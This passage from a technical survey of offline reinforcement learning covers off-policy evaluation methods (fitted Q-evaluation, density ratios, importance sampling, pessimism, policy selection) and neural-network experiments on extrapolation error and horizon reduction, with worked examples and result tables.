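| 0.9 | 1.23 | below 25% | below 33% |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | below 2.7% | below 3.9% |

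The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the last two rows show. In Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee, the effective horizon changes from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ√C). At γ = 0.9, the new horizon is 10 for C = 1, 18 for C = 1.1 and 71 for C = 1.2.

*Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives a similar guarantee and notes that no C below 1/γ² works for its hard problem. The guarantee also requires the data to cover the starting features, because accurate predictions on the logged data help little if the process starts elsewhere.

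Low shift is easier to check in practice than concentrability, because Σ and Σ_next are averages that an analyst can estimate from the log. It also works with realizability alone. But C = 1 typically means that the data already follow the target policy's long-run behavior, and off-policy evaluation is meant for data that do not.

The condition can also fail even when FQE converges, as it does with a full table of values. In the stay-or-go log, 1% of the records start in s₁ and 50.5% end there, so with such a table C is at least 50.5 for both target policies, including "always stay", which never visits s₁.

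### Density ratios and a second function class

Marginalized importance sampling weights each record once, by how often the target policy visits its state and action relative to the data:

w^π(s, a) = μ^π(s, a)/μ^D(s, a)

The policy's value is the average of w^π times the reward, divided by 1−γ. In the stay-or-go log at γ = 0.9, the weight under "always go" is 0.2 for "go" in s₀ and 90 for s₁. These weights do not multiply from step to step. However, they depend on the unknown transitions, so the analyst has to learn them or search over candidates.

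One such method, which Jiang and Xie call MQL, starts from the error identity

J_f(π) − J(π) = E_{μ^D}[w^π · (f − T^π f)]/(1−γ)

The method needs a second class W of candidate weight functions. For each f, it finds the w in W that maximizes the absolute value of the weighted average of the temporal-difference errors, then selects the f with the smallest maximum. The true value function has zero Bellman error everywhere, so all its weighted averages are zero apart from sampling noise. If W contains w^π, any f whose weighted averages are all near zero must also give nearly the right value for the policy. The method avoids the double-sampling problem because it never squares a temporal-difference error.

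If F contains Q^π and W contains w^π, the error is at most about

(V_max · ‖W‖_∞/(1−γ)) · √(log(|F||W|/δ)/n)

where ‖W‖_∞ is the largest weight that any function in W assigns. Realizability of two classes replaces completeness.

In the reachable-state problem of Foster and colleagues, the wrong candidate f₁ had a Bellman error of −2.25 in the reachable quarter of the intermediate states and +0.75 in the rest, for an average of zero. A weight of 4 on the reachable states and 0 on the others changes the average to −2.25, which shows that f₁ is wrong. But an analyst who doesn't know which states are reachable must include a weight function in the second class, W, for every possible set of reachable states. With a billion intermediate states, log|W| is then about 560 million, and the error bound is useless for any realistic amount of logged data. The method is efficient only if the analyst knows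 enough about the density ratio to keep W small.

W doesn't have to contain the exact ratio, however. Any weight function that gives the same weighted average for every possible Bellman error will do. If those errors are linear in φ, one suitable choice is

w(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀΣ⁻¹E_{μ^π}[φ]

At γ = 0 these are the regression weights from the painkiller example, 6 for the first drug and 8 for the second. They are finite even though the true density ratio for the untried pill is infinite.

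A related method swaps the roles of the two classes, learning w directly and using the functions in F as tests. It uses the fact that the target policy's discounted visits to a state must equal its starts there plus γ times its arrivals. Unlike Q^π, which always exists, w^π does not exist if the log lacks a state that the policy visits.

Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn such tests into confidence intervals. For each test function, they average the weighted temporal-difference errors of a candidate f and divide by the typical size of the test function on the data. They add a small constant to the divisor so that tests with little data have little influence. They keep every candidate whose averages are all close to zero, within a threshold that shrinks as 1/√n. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest policy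 value among these candidates.

An analyst can also combine test functions designed for completeness with candidate density ratios. The guarantee then holds if either assumption is correct, much as the doubly robust estimator in bandits can rely on either a reward model or importance weights.

The method takes more computation because it requires a nested optimization, in which an objective is minimized over one function class and maximized over the other. Jiang and Xie attribute the method's limited use in practice partly to the difficulty of doing this with neural networks.

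### Importance sampling over whole trajectories

Importance sampling on full returns needs neither bootstrapping nor a value function. If the target policy is never more than C times as likely as the behavior policy to take any action, the product of the ratios over H steps is at most C^H. Jiang and Xie bound the error by about

V_max · √(C^H log(1/δ)/n)

Their example of how wasteful this can be has one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The behavior policy chooses between them with equal probability, while the target policy always takes the first. Over ten steps, without discounting, the target policy's value is 10.

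A logged trajectory matches the target policy with probability 1/1,024. Each matching trajectory contributes 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 to the average, and every other trajectory contributes zero. The estimate is unbiased, but with 1,000 trajectories its standard error is about 10, and there is a 38% chance that no trajectory matches and the estimate is 0.

The same 1,000 trajectories contain about 5,000 uses of the first action. Even if its reward had noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of those 5,000 rewards, times ten, would estimate the policy's value with a standard error of 0.14. Importance sampling needs about 5 million trajectories to reach that precision, even when the rewards have no noise.

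Value-based methods combine all the records from a given state, while importance sampling weights each sequence of actions separately. If a policy chooses ten actions by coin toss and always stays in the same state, there are 1,024 possible sequences, but a value-based method can pool the data from all of them. Refinements of importance sampling such as the doubly robust estimator reduce the variance but do not, in general, remove its exponential dependence on the horizon.

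Importance sampling remains practical for short horizons or small changes to the policy. If C is 1 + 1/H, then C^H stays below 2.72 for any horizon H. With ten steps, this means the target policy can make any action at most 10% more likely than the behavior policy does.

Importance sampling also doesn't require the recorded state to contain everything that matters. If a hospital's records omit relevant facts about a patient, an analyst can restore the Markov property by treating the entire history as the state. But Jiang and Xie point out that the density ratio of a history is the same product of action ratios that importance sampling uses, so the other methods lose most of their advantage.

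### Pessimism in policy learning

A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. In the stay-or-go log with 1,000 records and γ = 0.9, the smallest possible standard errors were 0.45 for "always stay" and 2.85 for "always go". Suppose the true values are 5 and 3, and the estimates are 5.2 and 7.0. The learner then picks "always go", whose true value is 2 lower than that of "always stay".

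Pessimistic methods compare policies by lower confidence limits instead of estimated values. With limits set two standard errors below the estimates, "always stay" has a limit of 4.3 and the other policy 1.3, so the learner picks "always stay". If all the limits are valid, the value lost relative to any given policy is at most the gap between that policy's true value and its limit. Large errors in the estimates for other, poorly covered policies do not affect this bound.

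Jiang and Xie describe a way to compute such limits without knowing the coverage. It keeps every function in F with a small estimated Bellman error for a given policy, and uses the lowest policy value among them as the limit. It then selects the policy with the highest limit. Compared with any policy π_c, the loss is at most about

(V_max/(1−γ)) · √(C_{π_c} log(|F||Π|/δ)/n)

where Π is the set of candidate policies and C_{π_c} is the concentrability coefficient of π_c alone. Without pessimism, the bound contains the largest coefficient of any policy in Π.

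This guarantee for pessimism assumes that F contains the value function of every candidate policy and is complete for π_c. If F omits a policy's true value function, the lower limit on that policy's value may be too high, and the learner may choose the policy because of this error. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) extends pessimism to logs that record only each trajectory's total reward. It gives a sample size of order H⁴C/e², where C is the concentrability of the best policy and e is the tolerated loss, but it still assumes completeness.

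Pessimism also does not make an estimate more accurate. In the unsolvable two-state example with rewards between 0 and 1, the value of s₀ at γ = 0.9 can be anything from 0 to 9. A pessimistic method returns 0 whatever the true value is. That may be a sensible reason to avoid the policy, but it does not reveal the policy's actual value, which off-policy evaluation is meant to estimate.

Practical algorithms often replace these limits with a penalty that keeps the learned policy's action probabilities close to the behavior policy's. Jiang and Xie object that this controls only the ratio of those probabilities at each step, and the ratios still multiply over a trajectory.

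### Checking the error without new data

For linear classes, an analyst can detect some warning signs by estimating the shift coefficient C, the spectral radius of γΣ⁻¹Σ_cr and the smallest singular value of A from the log. Holdout validation works for a single round of FQE because the labels are fixed, so it can reveal that a class is too small to fit them. But it cannot show whether the labels are right, as in the unsolvable two-state example.

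A more modest goal is to pick the best of several candidate policies without knowing their exact values. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is as hard as off-policy evaluation in the worst case. (The first author is not the Liu of the lower bound above.)

The proof turns any selection method into an evaluation method. Like the policy-choice version of the chain, it adds a first choice between taking a fixed reward r and entering the original problem and following the target policy there. The option selected shows whether the target policy is worth more or less than r. If the value lies between 0 and 100, the first comparison uses r = 50, the second uses 25 or 75, and each later one halves the remaining range. Seven comparisons locate the value to within 1. If selection needed little data, evaluation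 would therefore need little data too.

Without further assumptions about the problem, selecting among candidate policies can require on the order of A^(H−1)/e² trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps and e the tolerance. For two actions, 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 52 million. Particular cases can be much easier. For example, if all the candidates have the same value, any choice is correct, though evaluating them may still be hard.

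FQE can rank candidate policies when its assumptions hold, but someone has to choose its function class and other settings. Liu and colleagues note that most papers on offline reinforcement learning avoid this issue by tuning their algorithms on results from the real environment, which an offline learner does not have.

Their own method, IBES, ranks candidate value functions by Bellman error. For each candidate q, it trains a regression g to predict the temporal-difference error δ from the state and action, then averages

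2gδ − g²

over the data. If g equals the mean of δ at each state and action, the result is the average squared Bellman error. When that mean is 0.5 and g is 0.4, the formula gives 0.24 instead of 0.25, so small mistakes in g do little harm. The regression targets are fixed for each candidate, so ordinary validation can choose the size of the network.

IBES needs data that cover an optimal policy as well as the candidates, and it needs at least one candidate close to the optimal value function. Liu and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with two candidates, one that is 100 times the optimal value function and one that is the optimal value function plus some noise. The first leads to perfect decisions because multiplying by 100 preserves the ranking of actions, but its Bellman error is huge, so IBES picks the second even with unlimited data.

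On two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Acrobot, and on randomized versions of both, IBES needed less data than other methods based on Bellman error. FQE did well when the log covered all the candidates, but sometimes badly overestimated one of them. Using FQE to pick the ten most promising candidates and IBES to choose among them performed consistently well.

Results on two Atari games, Seaquest and Breakout, were much worse. Liu and colleagues trained 90 policies per game with conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic algorithm, and compared FQE's estimates with the policies' true performance. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, was 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout. Ignoring ties, this means FQE ranked 56% and 51% of policy pairs correctly. In a separate policy selection test on the same games, none of FQE, IBES or their combination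 consistently beat choosing a policy at random.

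## Experiments with neural networks

Theorists constructed the hard problems in the earlier sections, choosing states, features and logs that make evaluation fail. Ordinary tasks may be easier. Experiments with neural networks can show whether similar errors arise in tasks that weren't designed to cause them.

Most of these experiments search for a good policy instead of evaluating a fixed one, which adds a second source of error, the overestimation that pessimistic methods guard against. Suppose every state has ten actions, all rewards are zero, and each state leads to a single new state regardless of the action. The fitted function's Bellman errors are independent across actions, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If the target policy is chosen in advance, the errors partly cancel along its path, and at γ = 0.99 the value error has a standard deviation of about 7. A learner that always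 takes the action with the highest prediction gets the largest of ten errors at every step, which is 1.54 on average, so it overestimates the value by an average of 154. At γ = 0, the standard deviation for the fixed policy is 1 and the learner's average overestimate is 1.54.

### Actions missing from the log

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs missing from the log. These estimates are harmful because bootstrapped targets use the predicted value of the learned policy's next action, even if that action was never taken in that state. The paper lists three causes. The log may contain nothing similar to the pair, the logged next states may occur in the wrong proportions, or the training loss may give most of its weight to pairs that the policy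 rarely visits. All three can also affect the evaluation of a fixed policy.

The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to predict values and another to choose actions with high predicted values. An offline DDPG learner received one of three logs:

- every transition from a million steps of another DDPG agent's training, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety;
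- the growing log of another DDPG agent, with both agents learning from the same records at the same time;
- a million transitions from a fully trained agent.

In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, but only the collecting agent chose the actions that were logged. When that agent overestimated an action, it tried the action and recorded the worse-than-expected result. The offline learner couldn't try actions, so its mistakes went uncorrected. With the expert log, it soon preferred actions the expert never took.

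These runs do not show how much of the error comes from maximization, because the learned policy kept changing to favor actions with high value estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error can be positive or negative, but that maximization turns it into persistent overestimation. Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only actions that resemble those in the log. A follow-up on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), used data from a single behavior policy. Existing offline algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of batch-constrained Q-learning did best.

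More data from the same source may not help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a similar algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), on expert records from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The learned policy's actual returns were negative, while its predicted values were enormous. Adding more expert records did not close the gap, because the errors concerned actions the expert did not take.

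A small grid world in the same paper comes closer to separating the two sources of error. The goal is in one corner, but the behavior policy usually walks to a different one. When the backups took the maximum over all actions, large errors spread from rarely visited squares into well-covered ones. Much less error spread when the backups evaluated the behavior policy, but that policy performs poorly. Kumar and colleagues recommend a compromise, maximizing only over actions that the behavior policy takes with reasonable probability. The comparison shows the harm from maximizing over unfamiliar actions, but it does not test the usual task in off-policy evaluation, which is to evaluate a fixed target policy that differs from the behavior policy.

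### Evaluating a fixed policy with pre-trained features

The clearest test of that task is *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021). Two of the researchers had also proved the lower bound for the chain of states, and the team wanted to know whether such amplification occurs in practice. The target policy never changes in these experiments, so maximization cannot cause any of the error.

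The experiments used six standard control tasks. For each task, a policy was trained online, and the final policy became the target. The features came from the last hidden layer of the value network in the same training run. A linear function of these features can reproduce that network's predictions, so they are about as good as an analyst could hope for. Each log combined a million samples from the target policy with either up to two million from a random policy or one million from one of four weaker policies.

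Importance sampling would work well here, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because at least a third of the data comes from the target policy. For the same reason concentrability should be no more than about 3. In ordinary regression with a correct model, the additional records would do no harm. But they made both LSTD and FQE less accurate. For LSTD, the root mean square errors over 100 states were:

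| Random samples added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The true values average about 321 in Hopper and 337 in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. The error therefore rose from 0.7% to 5% of the average true value in Hopper and from 4% to 20% in Walker2d.

FQE could do far worse, with error that in some cases grew exponentially with the number of rounds, as it does when the stability condition fails. Wang and colleagues then compared FQE's error with the difference in value between the target policy and the weaker policy whose data they had added. The error was at least as large as this difference in 19 of 24 comparisons. In nine of them it exceeded 1,000, including one on CartPole, a pole-balancing task where the average value is about 90. Four of the five comparisons where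 the error was smaller came from HalfCheetah, where the differences in value were large.

The authors used the true error to select the best of five ridge penalties for these figures. An analyst with only a log could not do that, and the choice of penalty made a large difference once the log included random data.

Part of the error may arise because a linear function of the features fits poorly in states that only the random policy visits. In a simulation from the paper, poor fit cannot be the cause because the values are exactly linear in the features. The simulation uses 100 random features, γ = 0.99 and noiseless rewards. FQE's error still grew exponentially on datasets of 100 and 200 records, though more slowly on the larger one. Solving the linear equations directly would have given the exact weights, as LSTD did in the two-state example where FQE diverged.

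### One step of policy improvement

If evaluating new policies is unreliable, a learner might do better to avoid it. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, using D4RL, a collection of logged datasets for simulated robots. Their one-step method evaluates only the behavior policy, which produced the data, then improves it once while limiting how far the new policy can move. The bootstrapped targets use next actions from the behavior policy, so the evaluation is on-policy. The usual iterative methods re-evaluate the policy after every change.

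The best one-step variant beat the best previously reported iterative result on 10 of 16 datasets and tied on one. The paper also compared one-step and iterative versions of the same algorithm, tuning each over six settings with access to the real environment. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100:

| Dataset | One step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, moderately good policy | 55.6 | 47.4 |
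| Walker2d, moderately good policy | 85.6 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, moderately good policy | 83.3 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 16.3 |

To find out why the iterative version performed poorly, Brandfonbrener and colleagues saved policies at various points in its training on HalfCheetah. They evaluated each one again with a new value network, trained from scratch on separate data from the same behavior policy. The new network was not used to choose the policy, so its errors came only from evaluating a fixed policy. These errors grew as the policy moved away from the behavior policy.

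The original value network also systematically overestimated the policies' values, while the new networks did not. The learner had repeatedly optimized its policy against estimates from the same records, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues call iterative error exploitation. They explain the overestimation with the error series from earlier, in which Bellman errors add up along the policy's path like extra rewards. Each round of improvement moves the policy toward states where this false reward is high, and the next evaluation spreads the overestimate to the states that lead there.

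Both evaluation error and maximization error were therefore present. The one-step method limits both, but it uses less of the information in the log. With random data, the behavior policy's values are a poor guide to the return a good policy could achieve, and it takes several rounds of improvement to propagate a distant reward back to earlier states. Repeated evaluation can help there if coverage is good enough to keep the errors small. In the paper's experiments mixing random HalfCheetah data with data from the better policy, the one-step method did better once a small share of the data came from the better policy.

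Goo and Niekum (2021) reached a similar result in *You Only Evaluate Once* with a different algorithm that also evaluates only once. The algorithm was competitive with iterative methods on part of D4RL, and sometimes better than all of them.

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) is mostly about steps that change the policy. It splits one large change into several smaller ones, each starting from the previous policy. The method was tested on nine D4RL tasks with TD3+BC, which penalizes a policy for departing from the logged actions. When the total change was moderately large, the average score was 79.9 with four small steps and 41.9 with one large step.

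Most of that gain was already present after the first small step. The final policy scored only about 9 points higher than the first of the four, so the first must have averaged about 71. The first policy also supplies the next actions for the bootstrapped targets, and it stays closer to the logged actions than the policy from one large step does. The result is consistent with less extrapolation during value training, but Choi and colleagues caution that they did not show that the value estimates were more accurate.

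### The case against value learning as the main bottleneck

A policy can perform badly even when the value estimates are good. The learner still has to turn those estimates into actions, a step called policy extraction, and the policy then has to act sensibly in states that the log does not contain. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that these later steps are often what limits performance.

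One study combined different value-learning methods with three ways of extracting a policy, and varied the amount of data for each step separately, across eight environments and 15,488 training runs. One extraction method, advantage-weighted regression, imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those with high estimated value. Another, DDPG+BC, moves the policy's actions directly toward higher predicted values, with a penalty for departing from the logged actions. DDPG+BC was as good or better in 15 of 16 settings.

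On a simulated walker with exploratory data, the scores were:

| Value-learning method | Weighted imitation | DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which approximates the best policy's values | 99 | 191 |
| SARSA, which evaluates the behavior policy | 94 | 193 |

Changing the extraction method nearly doubled the score, while changing the value-learning method hardly affected it.

Park and colleagues also studied generalization. They took policies trained offline on six tasks, continued training them online, and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the additional training made no difference to the policy's accuracy on the logged states or on held-out states from the same source. Accuracy improved only in the states that the policy itself reached, and accuracy in those states best predicted performance. They recommend collecting data with broad coverage, even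 if many of the recorded actions are poor.

The study supports its conclusion for the methods it tested, but those methods already avoid the worst bootstrapping errors. They all train the value function without using the learned policy. SARSA and a contrastive method estimate the behavior policy's values, and IQL uses only actions that appear in the log. The comparison therefore does not test the feedback between policy and value estimates that caused problems in the earlier experiments.

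It also measures how well policies perform, which gives little information about how accurately the networks predict their values. A poor extraction method lowers the quality of the learned policy but does not make a given policy harder to evaluate.

One environment in the study, antmaze-large, did not fit the pattern. A robot has to find its way through a large maze, with a reward only at the goal, and the logged trajectories are long and mostly unhelpful. The value-learning method mattered most in this long-horizon task, where SARSA scored zero with every extraction method and IQL scored between 12 and 24.

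### A billion transitions

A year later, several of the same researchers tested whether enough data would let standard algorithms solve long-horizon tasks (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*). They generated up to a billion transitions for each of four tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In two of the tasks a robot arm solves a button puzzle, in another it rearranges eight cubes, and in the last a simulated humanoid walks through a giant maze.

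The experiments were designed to exclude other difficulties. The learner received exact positions instead of camera images, and the tests left out goals that might require generalizing beyond the data. The same algorithms generally did well on versions with fewer cubes or buttons, using data from the same kind of script, so the way the data were collected was not an obvious problem.

Their main remedy was to bootstrap less often. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards and only then uses a prediction:

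r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿf(sₙ, π)

With n-step targets, the prediction has weight γⁿ instead of γ. At the paper's discount of 0.999, one-step targets have an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. For 25-step targets, the weight is 0.975 and the effective horizon is about 40 bootstrapped updates. The true values are still discounted at 0.999 per step, so distant rewards count as much as before.

The table shows success rates in percent for three methods. The first two are both SAC with a penalty for departing from the logged actions, one trained on one-step targets and the other on n-step targets. The third, SHARSA, is the paper's own method.

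| Task | Method | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-button puzzle | One-step targets | 17 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| 20-button puzzle | 25-step targets | 0 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| 20-button puzzle | SHARSA | 0 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| 24-button puzzle | One-step targets | 9 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| 24-button puzzle | 25-step targets | 0 | 16 | 21 | 36 |
| 24-button puzzle | SHARSA | 0 | 57 | 64 | 71 |
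| Eight cubes | One-step targets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight cubes | 50-step targets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight cubes | SHARSA | 0 | 16 | 36 | 21 |

With one-step targets, a thousandfold increase in data barely changed the results. Networks with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, helped on some tasks but did not solve them. Eight other changes, including longer training and different architectures, did not solve them either. In the maze, with 10 million transitions, 50-step targets raised the success rate from 25% to 82%. A contrastive method that does not bootstrap reached 84%.

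These success rates do not show whether the value estimates were wrong, so Park and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, a combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, so the correct values are known exactly.

One experiment compared one-step and 64-step versions of deep Q-learning, each with data that evenly covered its own type of target. Their temporal-difference errors were similar, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its values, and these grew with distance from the end. The error identity explains how this can happen. If each backup adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total is about 410 after 4,096 one-step backups, but only 6.4 with 64-step targets, which need 64 backups.

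Unseen actions cannot explain the difference, because the one-step data included both actions in every state. The experiment therefore isolates the buildup of error over a long horizon better than the robot tasks do, although it is not quite a test of evaluating a fixed policy, because the algorithm still takes a maximum over the two actions. The data also favored long targets, since half of the 64-step sequences contained only correct actions.

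### What the larger datasets change in the dispute

The two studies by Park and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. The 2024 study mostly used shorter tasks and found that policy extraction and generalization mattered more than the choice of value-learning method. The 2025 study reduced those two problems with more data, more expressive policies and familiar goals, but the standard algorithms still failed on long-horizon tasks. This shows that value learning can be a bottleneck, but not that it is the main one with a typical dataset, where the other problems remain.

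Even in the 2025 study, part of the difficulty came from the policy. On the cube task, n-step targets alone never succeeded. Success required a hierarchical policy, in which one network proposes an intermediate goal up to 50 steps away and another chooses actions to reach it. With a billion transitions, hierarchical imitation without a value function succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 21% for SHARSA. On the puzzles, the same imitation method succeeded at most 6% of the time, so the value function was essential there.

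SHARSA combines such a policy with n-step targets. It estimates the value of reaching intermediate goals under the logged behavior, samples 32 goals that resemble those in the log, and pursues the one with the highest estimate. This resembles the one-step improvement of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, applied to goals instead of single actions. SHARSA's value training avoids maximizing over unseen actions. Replacing that training with IQL, which comes closer to maximizing, did not improve the results.

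### Choosing how far to follow the log

Longer targets rely less on bootstrapping but more on the actions the behavior policy took. Suppose action A leads to a reward of 10 if the next action is right and 0 otherwise, while action B always leads to a reward of 5. If the behavior policy chooses the right next action 20% of the time, two-step targets for A average 2 (ignoring the discount), and the learner prefers B. For a policy that always chooses the right next action, a one-step target with an accurate prediction of the next value would correctly value A at 10. More data from the same behavior policy would make the two-step estimate more precise but would not correct it. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the best policy, and describes three ways this happens.

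Several methods from 2026 are designed to keep the benefit of long targets without this bias. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps one-step targets and uses longer stretches of the log only to set bounds on the value estimates. The best policy's value cannot be lower than what the logged actions earn on average, so the method penalizes estimates that violate inequalities of this kind. Results kept improving as the stretches grew to 64 steps, the longest tested. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) discusses another option, generating artificial trajectories under the target policy with a learned model of the environment. This removes the behavior policy's choices from the target but introduces the model's errors.

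Other methods vary the number of steps that a value update spans. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) presents a method that learns which length and intermediate goal give the highest value. It outperformed fixed-length methods across 50 simulated tasks. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. The target continues along the log as long as the value network's estimate for the recorded action is at least as high as its estimate for the best of several actions sampled from an imitation of the behavior policy. Otherwise, the method falls back to a one-step target.

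In the example above, this rule would skip the records with a wrong follow-up action, provided the value network already ranks the two follow-ups correctly. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the combination lock, the method avoided the failures of both one-step and fixed multi-step targets at every length they tried. It also did better than earlier methods on long robot tasks. Like the other 2026 methods, it is designed to find a good policy. To evaluate a fixed target policy, the rule would need to check whether that policy is likely to take the recorded action, not whether the action looks best.
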